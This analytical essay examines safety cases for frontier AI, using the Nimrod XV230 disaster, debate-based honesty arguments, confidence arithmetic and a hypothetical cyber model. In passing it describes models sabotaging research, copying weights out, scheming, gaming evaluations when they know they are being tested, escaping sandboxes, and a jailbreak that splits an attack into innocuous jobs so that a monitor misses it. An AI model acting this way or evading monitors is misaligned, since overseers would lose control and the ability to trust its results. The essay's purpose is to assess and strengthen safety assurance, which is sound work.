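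Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments. thezvi thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and would undermine them far more if the model were dangerously misaligned. It is hard to answer this second point with average results from ordinary models, because the safety case has to cover the rare model that has a reason to pass the test.

### Training a model to be honest through debate

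A developer could rely less on tests of a finished model if the training method gave good reason to expect the model to be honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, explores this idea for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it by reporting false results. As the agent becomes better than people at this work, they can no longer judge its answers unaided. In a debate, a second AI system of similar ability looks for flaws in the agent's answer and a judge decides which system has argued better, in the hope that pointing out a lie is easier than defending one.

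The safety case would rest on four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during deployment, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Debate scores could support the first claim only if the agent really tried during training. An agent that held back its best arguments would keep abilities and habits that training did not affect, so the developer needs some guarantee that the agent explored them.

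The second claim has the largest gap. A dishonest debater might win with an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can't find the false step. The theoretical case for debate is strongest when debaters have unlimited computing power. The institute's researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether the method works for real systems, whose computing power is limited. The third claim also lacks evidence from a real deployment, where the agent would meet tasks unlike those it trained on.

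Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI come too late. The debate sketch partly answers this objection, because the developer would have to choose the training method with the safety argument in mind.

The fourth claim limits where a developer could use the argument. If an agent runs 500 experiments and falsifies one, other researchers will probably find the error when they try to build on it. If the same agent has access to the company's model weights and copies them to an outside server once, its honesty in the other 499 tasks doesn't prevent the harm. The sketch mainly covers settings like the first, where a few bad actions can't cause severe harm, so a developer would still need strict access controls to keep the agent in such a setting.

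## What separates a strong safety case from a checklist?

A checklist records that people carried out certain steps, while a safety case has to explain why the results of those steps make the top-level claim true. A developer can complete a checklist by testing its model, attacking its safeguards and training its response team. Readers still wouldn't know whether the model is safe to release, because the results could have been bad, or good but irrelevant to the danger.

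Rushby observes in *Safety Cases for Certification* that engineering standards usually define only the evidence a company must produce and leave the claims and the argument implicit. His example is a coverage score, which measures how thoroughly tests have exercised the decisions in a program. Rushby asks whether a high score is evidence of good testing or of good requirements. If nobody has written down the answer, a regulator can't judge whether a new kind of test would serve the same purpose.

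Checklists are still very useful. They remind tired engineers of familiar steps they might otherwise forget. Two auditors using the same list will usually agree within an afternoon, whereas two reviewers can argue about a safety case for weeks. Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, finds that prescribed methods work well in fields that change slowly, because they preserve the lessons of the past, but are less suitable when the problems and methods are new. Most of frontier AI is new in this sense, but some of the work is routine. For example, somebody has to confirm that the model on sale is the version the testers examined, because otherwise the safety case is about the wrong model.

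Developers can use both a safety case and a checklist. Lord Cullen recommended this combination for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha disaster, as Wilkinson points out, and Britain and Australia adopted it.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a fire broke out on Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, shortly after refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died.

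Charles Haddon-Cave, the senior barrister who led the inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In his summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay beside a fuel tank and touched a very hot duct. The danger had built up over twenty years. The manufacturer fitted the first hot duct in about 1969, its successor company added another part to the system in about 1979, and engineers installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

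The Nimrod had a safety case that should have caught this combination. It took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost over £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The defence company BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod carried out the third. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser.

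BAE's staff did list the fatal hazard, as H73, but they never assessed it properly and left it "Open" and "Unclassified". They left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 BAE gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately didn't disclose how much was missing. QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team didn't read them carefully, and later classified H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004, while work on the safety case continued, a hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

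The ministry could have passed a fairly demanding checklist even though nobody had a good reason to believe that the risk was tolerable. It had a safety case, the hazard that killed the crew had been identified, an independent adviser had signed, and H73 had eventually received a risk category.

Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but it came from a younger aircraft, and many of the flights took place before the refuelling equipment was permanent. The air force had also used its Nimrods much more heavily since the late 1990s. Anthropic's argument from continuity between models has the same weakness, and the company was right to give it less weight for Mythos Preview.

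### What Haddon-Cave found wrong with safety cases

The Nimrod safety case was an extreme example of common faults. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases. Many were far too long, partly because consultants padded them to justify their invoices. Trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. For older aircraft, the writers described the original design and ignored decades of wear. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the procedure, but not whether the argument was right. Once approved, the documents sat unused.

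He also objected that the consultants who wrote them often had little practical knowledge of the aircraft, and some may never have seen one. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their base, RAF Kinloss, helped to write the Nimrod case, and very few people there knew that it existed. At an AI company, the people with comparable practical knowledge are those who review flagged accounts. They know which alerts their colleagues have learned to ignore, so they need to help write any safety case that relies on those alerts.

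The most serious fault was that writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking why a hazard might make it unsafe. Haddon-Cave therefore recommended renaming the document a "Risk Case", shortening it, writing it in-house, and giving front-line staff a major role. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry later reviewed the idea of risk cases and rejected it.

Haddon-Cave recalls that Lord Cullen heard similar complaints about railway safety cases at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, years before the Nimrod accident. One witness told Cullen that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The same faults appeared in military aviation and railways, which had different regulators, so carelessness at BAE can't be the only explanation.

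Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He believes a competent Nimrod safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

### The same evidence as a checklist and as an argument

Suppose a developer wants to sell public access to a model that has reached Google's Cyber uplift level 1. The model would run only on the developer's own servers. Staff have five pieces of evidence and record them in a checklist:

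| Step | Result | Done? |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model's cyber capabilities | It can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems | Yes |
| Test whether the model refuses harmful requests | It refused 990 of 1,000 requests for attack code | Yes |
| Have a red team attack the safeguards | The team needed three weeks to find a jailbreak | Yes |
| Test the monitor that flags suspicious accounts | It flagged 950 of 1,000 harmful conversations | Yes |
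| Practise closing accounts | Staff closed each flagged account within an hour | Yes |

This is a generous checklist, since it includes the results as well as the steps. Every line is true and most of the results look good. Now suppose the developer has to turn the same evidence into an argument that public access, with these safeguards, will not add an unacceptable risk of a severe cyberattack:

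1. The model can help with severe attacks, so its release is safe only if the safeguards stop attackers from using that ability. The capability test supports this.
2. The model will refuse nearly all attackers who ask openly for attack code. The refusal test supports this.
3. Some attackers will disguise their requests, and a determined group will eventually get past the refusals. The red team did so in three weeks.
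4. The monitor will flag the attackers who get past the refusals.
5. Staff will then close their accounts before they can finish an attack. The practice run supports this, provided that an attack takes much longer than an hour.

The fourth step needs evidence that the monitor can recognise a disguised attack. The writer looks up how the monitor's testers chose their 1,000 conversations and finds that they used the openly worded requests from the refusal test. The developer has therefore shown that the monitor catches attackers whom the model would have refused anyway. But the red team's jailbreak splits an attack into small jobs that look like ordinary software maintenance, and nobody has tested the monitor on conversations of that kind.

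Suppose 100 attackers a year use the jailbreak. The monitor would miss five of them if it caught 95%, but 80 if it caught only 20%. The practice run doesn't help with those 80, because staff can't close an account that nobody has flagged.

Every line in the checklist is correct, but each covers only the red team's result or the monitor's result, and the problem is in how the two fit together. The Nimrod's designers created a similar problem by putting refuelling equipment and a hot duct in the same aircraft. Once somebody has found the gap, "test the monitor on every successful jailbreak" is a useful line to add to the checklist, so that the next team won't have to rediscover it.

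The developer can now run the monitor on the red team's conversations. If the monitor does badly, the developer can improve it or allow access only to security professionals who have proved their identity. Restricting access changes the top-level claim, so the developer would need new evidence about how well the identity checks work.

People can write out an argument and still miss such a gap. A careless writer could put the 95% figure beside the fourth step and move on. Haddon-Cave explains that the safety engineer Tim Kelly calls one version of this mistake a "prescriptive" safety case, in which a mass of detail looks convincing but doesn't form an argument. Kelly also warns that complicated, colourful diagrams can make their makers and readers overconfident. A diagram of the five steps above would look complete despite the gap, because every claim would have a box of evidence under it.

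### Seven tests of strength

The table sets out seven ways to tell a strong safety case from a weak one, using the same hypothetical model.

| Test | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Specific claim with a stated use | "The model is safe." | "For the next six months, public access through our servers, with these safeguards, will keep the added risk of a severe cyberattack below the agreed limit." |
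| Explicit reasoning | The writer cites the monitor's 95% score under "Monitoring". | The writer explains which attackers the monitor has to catch and shows that the test included them. |
| Search for defeaters | "No test is perfect." | "An attacker could spread the work over 20 accounts. We tried this, and the monitor missed it until we linked accounts by payment details." |
| Contrary evidence | The writer reports that the latest jailbreak took three weeks to find. | The writer adds that the first took two days, and that one member of the red team thinks a third is close. |
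| Assumptions and expiry | The writer assumes, without saying so, that no jailbreak will become public. | "This case stops being valid if anyone publishes a jailbreak that works on most requests." |
| Independent challenge | A reviewer reads the summary and signs it. | A reviewer sees the raw results, chooses some of the tests, and writes objections that the developer has to answer. |
| A real possibility of "no" | The company has announced the release date, and staff write the case to fit it. | Before testing, the company decides which results would stop the release and who has the authority to stop it. |

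The tests depend on each other. Reviewers can look for specific defeaters only if the claim is specific, since nobody can say exactly what would disprove "the model is safe". They also can't challenge evidence that the writer has left out. QinetiQ might have had this problem at the Nimrod handover even if its staff had read the reports and asked questions.

Expiry conditions are easy to neglect because everything in the safety case may be true on the day of release. They work best when they name an event that someone is already watching for, such as a published jailbreak or an upgrade that lets the model work unattended for a day instead of an hour. A promise to revise the case "if circumstances change" gives staff nothing specific to look for.

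The most important test is probably whether the case can reach a negative answer. If the company will release the model whatever the case concludes, the other six tests can improve the document but not the decision. Kelly, quoted by Haddon-Cave, describes "apologetic" safety cases, whose writers admit that something doesn't quite work but then explain why it is fine, because a redesign would cost too much. The Ministry of Defence's guidance has a section on what to do if the case concludes that the system is not safe enough. An AI developer could copy this with little effort by writing down in advance what it would do with a model it couldn't release.

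Evidence should also be able to change the conclusion. *Probative Blindness* uses its title as a term for safety work that raises people's confidence by more than it teaches them about real problems. Suppose the developer runs the refusal test ten more times with similar requests and gets 99% each time. Staff will feel more confident but learn almost nothing about disguised attacks. An afternoon running the monitor on the red team's jailbreak would teach them more, because the result could be bad enough to stop the release.

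These seven tests are more useful as questions to discuss with the people who wrote the case than as a checklist. If reviewers used them as a checklist, a case with a section called "Assumptions" would pass the fifth test whatever the section contained. The tests also don't yield a number for how confident a reviewer should be, and producing one is a harder problem.

### Does arguing for safety make people overconfident?

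Nancy Leveson, a professor of aerospace engineering at MIT, thinks safety cases have a more fundamental problem than careless writing. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) is the best-known source of the objection that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the main criticisms of the method.

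The person writing a safety case has to show that a system is safe. An engineer who finds that a monitor caught 95% of harmful conversations has evidence for the case and little reason to ask where the conversations came from. If asked to prove that the monitor doesn't work, the same engineer would check how the conversations were chosen as one of the first steps.

In testimony published by the MIT Energy Initiative as *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson also warns of a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time on elaborate arguments that the system is safe and do little to make it so. She uses the Nimrod as her example.

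Some safety engineers reject the objection. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a contributor to a system safety mailing list disputes that "confirmation bias" is the right term for what Leveson means. The contributor knows companies that present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and under safety case rules, and sees no systematic bias in the assessors. This is one person's experience, and it concerns the people who assess safety cases more than those who write them.

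A better reply is to have the writer search for defeaters, which are reasons why the claim may be false. Given Leveson's objection, this search seems to be missing. But writers may choose defeaters they can answer, so the search is more convincing if someone else does it and gets credit for each serious problem found, as a red team does for jailbreaks.

Independent review can help for the same reason, although QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case shows that calling a review independent guarantees little. AI companies also have to find reviewers who don't depend on the release going ahead.

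These measures probably reduce confirmation bias without removing it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of the bias. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, call this a credible criticism. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that cases treated as paperwork are likely to be written after the fact and to suffer from confirmation bias. It argues that engineers can make substantially better cases without new notations or tools.

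An engineer who expects a system to be safe can fill in a checklist as complacently as he can write a safety case. Haddon-Cave described the work on the Nimrod safety case as essentially a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise, so the accident is poor evidence that a checklist would have done better. Still, there is good evidence here that a bad safety case can itself do harm. The fire hazard would have been just as dangerous without one, but the expensive document gave the ministry false reassurance.

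### What safety engineers criticise in AI safety cases

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider some objections to safety cases easy to dismiss, including the claim that engineers only produce them at the end of development. In nuclear power or aviation, the answer is that good practice is to start at the beginning, but AI developers mostly can't say this. In a critique Habli co-wrote, Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI come too late.

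Feakins and colleagues think a safety case should grow out of risk management, with an argument that draws on the records engineers kept as they dealt with each hazard. Engineers who start with the argument are likely to produce what Haddon-Cave called paper safety. Feakins and colleagues don't accuse AI researchers of intending this, and they praise the rigour of many of the researchers' tests, but they think the misunderstanding has already spread. Britain's defence ministry expects work on safety to continue until a system goes out of service, but Bowen and colleagues, writing about AI, took British defence rules to mean that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling safety case.

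Greenblatt, a critic from the AI safety community, thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer this criticism in a similar way, replying that a proper safety case is for gathering evidence about risk throughout development. This reply works for a case that starts early, but it doesn't help a developer that has finished its model, wants to release it next month and has just begun to write the case.

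Hilton and colleagues propose separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining. Feakins and colleagues object that the stages affect each other, so separate cases could miss problems that arise between them. A developer could meet much of this objection by keeping one case and revising it at each stage. Hilton and colleagues also imply that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems, but Feakins and colleagues think culture may matter more as models become more capable and harder to understand. The Nimrod example supports this view, since Haddon-Cave found that budget cuts and constant reorganisation had distracted the ministry from safety while staff were working on the case.

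Feakins and colleagues sketch the kind of safety case they would prefer for a frontier model. Its top-level goal is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Beneath this goal are two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims, and the model having dangerous CBRN capabilities. For each, the developer has to give evidence of what it did during development, at deployment and afterwards.

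Their simplified analysis of the CBRN risk shows the method. The model learned about weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove every dangerous passage. The developer therefore trains the model with human feedback to refuse harmful requests. This training is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and training with human feedback can also make a model more inclined to flatter its users. A named risk owner has to decide whether to accept the remaining risks. The reader can see why the developer needed the refusals and what it tried first, while a typical AI safety case would show only that the model refuses dangerous requests.

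The sketch is more useful for organising decisions than for proving its conclusion. Its goal doesn't specify a use or setting, so it fails the first of the seven tests. The sketch also covers only two hazardous events, which isn't enough to support a claim about all catastrophic impact, because a model could pass on both and still help someone attack a power grid. For deceptive alignment, Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo in which deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Evaluation awareness may account for part of that drop, so a full case would have to show how much of it would persist in real use.

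Deciding how much risk to accept is also a problem. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity in a standard risk assessment would appear to be infinite. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm really is infinite, no effort is disproportionate, so the principle would never allow a release. Developers and regulators would still have to agree on a finite limit.

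Lee and colleagues try to make AI safety cases more consistent by classifying their parts. They name three types of claim: assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based (for example, that a model can't carry out a certain kind of attack). They name seven families of evidence: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, operational or field data, and model-based. A case can combine several types, and the categories may overlap.

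A reviewer could use the list to notice what evidence is missing. All five results in the hypothetical cyber case are empirical and come from before the release. Field data, such as records from a small trial with real customers, might show attackers behaving in ways that the red team hadn't thought of. But a developer could supply evidence from all seven families and still leave the monitor untested against the jailbreak, so someone also has to check that the evidence supports the claim.

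Lee and colleagues also point out a difficulty that aircraft makers rarely face. Many organisations build products on another company's model, and that company may update the model without telling them. A hospital could finish a careful safety case and be running a different model the next day. The safety case would need to state that it stops being valid whenever the model changes, and the hospital would need a way to find out about changes.

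### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases bring the benefits claimed for them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little serious research on whether the money and effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. In the main study they cite, Rinehart and colleagues collected seven claimed benefits, such as organising information better and making it clearer who is responsible for what. That study relied on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners, so it mostly shows what people believe. Habli and colleagues regard reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

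Proof that safety cases work is lacking partly because they are hard to study. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no manager will pay to develop the same aircraft twice, once with a safety case and once without. Severe accidents are also rare, so even a good method might not make a visible difference for decades. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that most other safety activities lack this kind of evidence. They think researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances.

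Alternatives to safety cases have some impressive results. In testimony published by the MIT Energy Initiative, Leveson contrasts 18 airliner crashes in 1955 with one major accident for American carriers in 2010, despite far more flying. Rushby classes the rules for aircraft software as prescriptive, so at least part of this record comes from an industry that told engineers which steps to follow. But aircraft engines, training and air traffic control also changed greatly over those 55 years, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the form of the rules. Aviation has also had decades of accidents to learn from, while frontier AI developers have no such record and want to avoid one.

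Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest studying how safety cases affect what engineers do, as well as whether accidents become rarer. AI developers could start now by recording each time that writing a case led someone to find a fault, run a new test or delay a release, and comparing the results with those of teams that used only a checklist. If a company wrote twenty safety cases and none changed anything, its managers would have good reason to suspect that the cases were only paperwork.

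## How much confidence can a safety case justify?

A reviewer can find every step of a safety case convincing and still have a small doubt about each one. Suppose a case depends on five claims all being true, and the reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true wouldn't change the reviewer's confidence in the others, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

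Claims in a real safety case are seldom independent, so a cautious reviewer can add up the doubts about them. If there is a 5% doubt about each of five claims, the doubts add up to 25%, so the probability that all five are true is at least 75%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that this lower bound holds for related claims too. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) mistakenly describe it as assuming independence in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*.

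Longer arguments do much worse:

| Number of claims, each held at 95% | Probability that all are true, if independent | Lower bound without independence | Confidence needed in each independent claim for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 75% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 99.7% |

Under this arithmetic, a safety case that spells out twenty assumptions gets a lower figure than one that states five and omits the rest, even though the model is equally dangerous. Barrett and colleagues also observe that more thorough cases tend to score worse. The figures are therefore a poor way to compare two companies' cases unless both cases are similarly detailed.

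Confidence in a case is also different from the risk stated in its top-level claim. A developer might claim that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and a reviewer might be 95% confident in the argument for that claim. If the argument is wrong, the chance could be much higher, say 10%. The reviewer's overall estimate is then 95% of 0.1% plus 5% of 10%, or about 0.6%. Most of that 0.6% comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so reducing the claimed 0.1% would barely lower the overall estimate.

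### Claims that fail together

Suppose the five claims all depend on one assumption, such as that the testers drew out the model's full abilities. If that assumption has a 95% chance of being true and nothing else can go wrong, the probability that all five claims are true is 95%, higher than 77%. But if the assumption is false, all five claims lose their support together. A reviewer who finds one claim false should therefore become much less sure of the other four.

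Shared assumptions weaken a safety case more when the developer relies on backup safeguards. If each of three safeguards could stop an attack alone, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, the probability that all three fail is 0.1%. But if engineers built all three from the same collection of known jailbreaks, there might be a 5% chance that a new kind of jailbreak defeats them all. The probability of total failure would then be at least 5%, which is 50 times as high, even though each safeguard still fails only 10% of the time.

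A safety case should therefore explain why its layers would fail for different reasons; separate names and test scores aren't enough. Barrett and colleagues give an organisational example: detecting incidents, revising the safety case and shutting the model down may all depend on the same staff and budget. Cutting that budget would then weaken all three.

### What clean tests can show

A developer that runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 3,000 trials about 5% of the time. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures.

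The true rate may be far lower, but these trials can't establish that. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure. Aviation has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that testing alone would take around 115,000 years to support a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, or more than a century with 1,000 copies on test. Regulators still certify airliners because they have other information besides the tests, and a developer that wants to claim a very low failure rate for an AI model needs other information too.

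*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from a limited number of tests. The method estimates the probability that each query will produce a bad behaviour, instead of only recording whether it did. A query might have a one in 100,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, which a pass/fail test would almost certainly miss. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so a developer can forecast how high it is likely to be after release. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the evaluation, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis.

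Both methods need test queries that resemble real use, but an attacker will try to find queries unlike those in the test. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past the safeguards, an ordinary user will rarely send one that does. An attacker can run a program that tries thousands of prompts until one works, then use that prompt every day. The 0.1% bound applies to prompts drawn at random from the tested population, so it doesn't limit how often this attacker succeeds.

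The bound on the failure rate is weaker when conditions change, even if nobody is attacking the model. A model that answered 3,000 short questions safely may behave differently when customers let it run code for hours. It may also have answered safely because it recognised that it was being tested. In either case, the developer hasn't measured the failure rate in deployment, and another 3,000 trials of the same kind won't help.

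### An attempt to put a number on a case

Barrett and colleagues asked whether a developer could calculate confidence in a complete argument. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's three-stage method. The safety case's writer builds a logically sound argument, looks for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and then decides whether any remaining doubts are small enough to accept. The writer assigns probabilities only after checking the logic.

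They applied the method to the part of Goemans and colleagues' cyber inability template that relies on monitoring for new kinds of attack. They wrote a hypothetical argument that the developer will detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down.

Each step has its own evidence and an assumption about that evidence, for example that a shutdown drill is representative of a real emergency. The argument also assumes no delay between the steps, which brings it to seven parts. Barrett and colleagues gave these parts illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%. Multiplying them gives about 17% for the whole argument. The doubts, meaning each part's shortfall from 100%, add up to 150%, so the lower bound is zero. For this small fragment of a much larger case to reach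 95%, each part would need about 99.3%.

It is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure that managers would switch off a profitable product within a day. Barrett and colleagues studied expert judgement as a source of such numbers. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of Metaculus, a forecasting site.

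Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters in the cyber template were to hold up. The panel put seven between 62% and 73%, including the defeater that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage because a reviewer can reproduce the result.

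But 50 copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people who learned different things. Good results on general forecasting questions also don't show that the panel can judge an AI company's shutdown procedure. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to do this work for now, perhaps with help from AI.

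### How defeaters change the estimate

One defeater in the seven-day argument is that attackers have sometimes gone undetected for weeks, which makes detection within a day doubtful. Another is that managers under pressure may not follow the shutdown procedure. Until the developer has dealt with a defeater, Assurance 2.0 treats the claim it affects as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on that claim, including the case's top-level claim.

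A developer with limited time has to choose which defeater to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues would begin with any that threaten the logic of the argument or would force a major redesign. They rank the others by how likely each is to hold up, how much refuting it would raise confidence, and how much work refuting it would take. In their example, refuting the doubt about detection raises confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the doubt about managers raises it only to 20%. The developer should therefore look at detection first, a conclusion that could be useful even though nobody should believe the 17% figure itself.

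They also recommend that people outside the company join the search. They compare the process to a trial, in which the defence lawyer doesn't have to be impartial because a prosecutor argues the other side. In one case they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident. According to someone involved, it helped that the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

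### What to do when the numbers can't be defended

Many safety engineers distrust calculations like these. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners, who mostly relied on peer review, defeaters and checklists. By Barrett and colleagues' count, 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Diemert and colleagues also report that two other researchers, Graydon and Holloway, tried to reproduce published examples of numerical methods with little success, and that some of the results were implausible.

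By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended for general use their earlier formulas, which multiplied probabilities or added doubts. Both give very low confidence figures and mostly ignore the structure of the argument. Their newer method considers why a claim has several supporting claims. For example, having both code analysis and testing should increase confidence if each can catch faults that the other misses.

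They still see a use for numbers, because words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure. But before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, although engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

Barrett and colleagues advise developers who can't defend an overall probability to use numbers only for comparisons, such as which of two arguments is stronger or which doubt matters most. They think a realistic goal is for the developer and the regulator to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of how carefully the developer has tried to reduce them.

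One proposal is to give the executives who make the decision a one-page graphic that separately rates the evidence, the argument, the agreement among reviewers and the numerical confidence. An executive could then see, for example, that the evidence is good but outside reviewers disagree about what it means, which a single average would hide. The evaluator could also sign a statement explaining which doubts they explored and what evidence would have disproved the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) similarly allow some risks to remain, but only if people accept them consciously and record the decision in the case.

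### How a safety case goes out of date

A safety case can become wrong even if the model doesn't change. In the earlier inability example, better prompting or new tools could raise non-experts' success on the hacking tasks from 14% to the apprentices' 35%, which would make the claim of inability false. An incident can also disprove an assumption. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, for example, showed that models under test don't always stay inside their test environment.

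In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI. Engineers already use the general idea for autonomous systems, where, as Diemert and colleagues explain, a case can be a "live" model that changes with the system because new evidence may invalidate old claims. Barrett and colleagues suggest research on updating confidence from safety performance indicators, which are measurements that staff track after release. For the hypothetical cyber model, the triggers for an update might look like this:

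| Trigger | Claim that loses support | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new prompting method doubles the model's score on hacking tasks | Testers drew out the model's full ability | Repeat the capability tests with the new method |
| The product gains a tool for running code unattended | The tests resembled real use | Test the safeguards again with the tool |
| The red team finds a jailbreak in two days instead of three weeks | The safeguards delay attackers long enough | Recalculate the risk and restrict access in the meantime |
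| A similar model escapes from another company's sandbox | Containment will hold | Try the same escape route on its own sandbox |

The developer needs to agree on the triggers for revising the safety case before release, because afterwards people may have a reason to excuse a shortfall, such as two days instead of three weeks. It also has to decide what happens to the product while staff revise the case. Google's framework sets no deadline for revisions, so customers could go on using a model whose safety case has already failed.

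Software can report that a measurement has crossed a limit only if someone thought to measure it. Barrett and colleagues encountered this problem with new kinds of cyberattack, which monitoring might not recognise. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, so that an attack the developer misses does less damage.

### Can companies reach high assurance in time?

Ryan Greenblatt, whose criticism of safety cases Feakins and colleagues answer, also argued in 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases in practice. He puts the chance at less than 20% if, within four years, companies build AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. He defines a high-assurance case as a thorough argument, which others can audit, that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is very low, perhaps below 0.25% over its lifetime.

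One obstacle is security. Greenblatt thinks the weights would very likely need RAND's security level 5, which means withstanding the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Google recommends no higher than level 4 for any of its CCLs.

The other obstacle is scheming, in which a model hides dangerous aims from its developer. Greenblatt describes an optimistic scenario, which he considers about 15% likely, where all the evidence about scheming is favourable. Even then, he might put the probability of scheming at around 3%, and the developer would have to reduce the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25%. Restrictions and monitoring might reduce it tenfold, which isn't quite enough, and he sees perhaps a 40% chance that even this couldn't be done without an excessive burden.

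AI could speed up the safety research. Greenblatt estimates that, on optimistic assumptions, it might add six years' worth of work before the most powerful systems arrive. But five of those years would come from AI systems so capable that the company would first need a strong safety case showing that they weren't sabotaging the research.

He doesn't expect companies to stop and wait. A pause long enough to solve these problems could last many years and would end a company's position at the frontier. He also thinks a relatively responsible company often shouldn't pause alone, because it could do more to reduce the risk from its rivals by keeping up with them. He would rather researchers analyse risks and look for clear evidence of danger than write safety cases that won't affect the decision.

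His numbers are personal judgements, and a reader who thinks scheming is much less likely will reach a different conclusion. They also concern catastrophes larger than those most of Google's CCLs address. A developer might make a good case that a cyber model adds little risk for the next six months and still be unable to make one for an AI that does all the developer's research.

Barrett and colleagues give the best reasons for writing a safety case even when confidence will be low. They found that trying to estimate confidence can improve a case even if the final number is unreliable. For example, a company might be deciding whether to offer a model to everyone or only to 50 verified customers. Its reviewers might be 60% confident in the case for public release and 85% confident in the one for restricted release. Both figures could be badly off, but if the difference comes from a known weakness,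 such as an untested monitor, the company has a good reason to start with the 50 customers. Greenblatt accepts that better information about risk could improve some decisions, but he expects it to have little effect on companies' behaviour.

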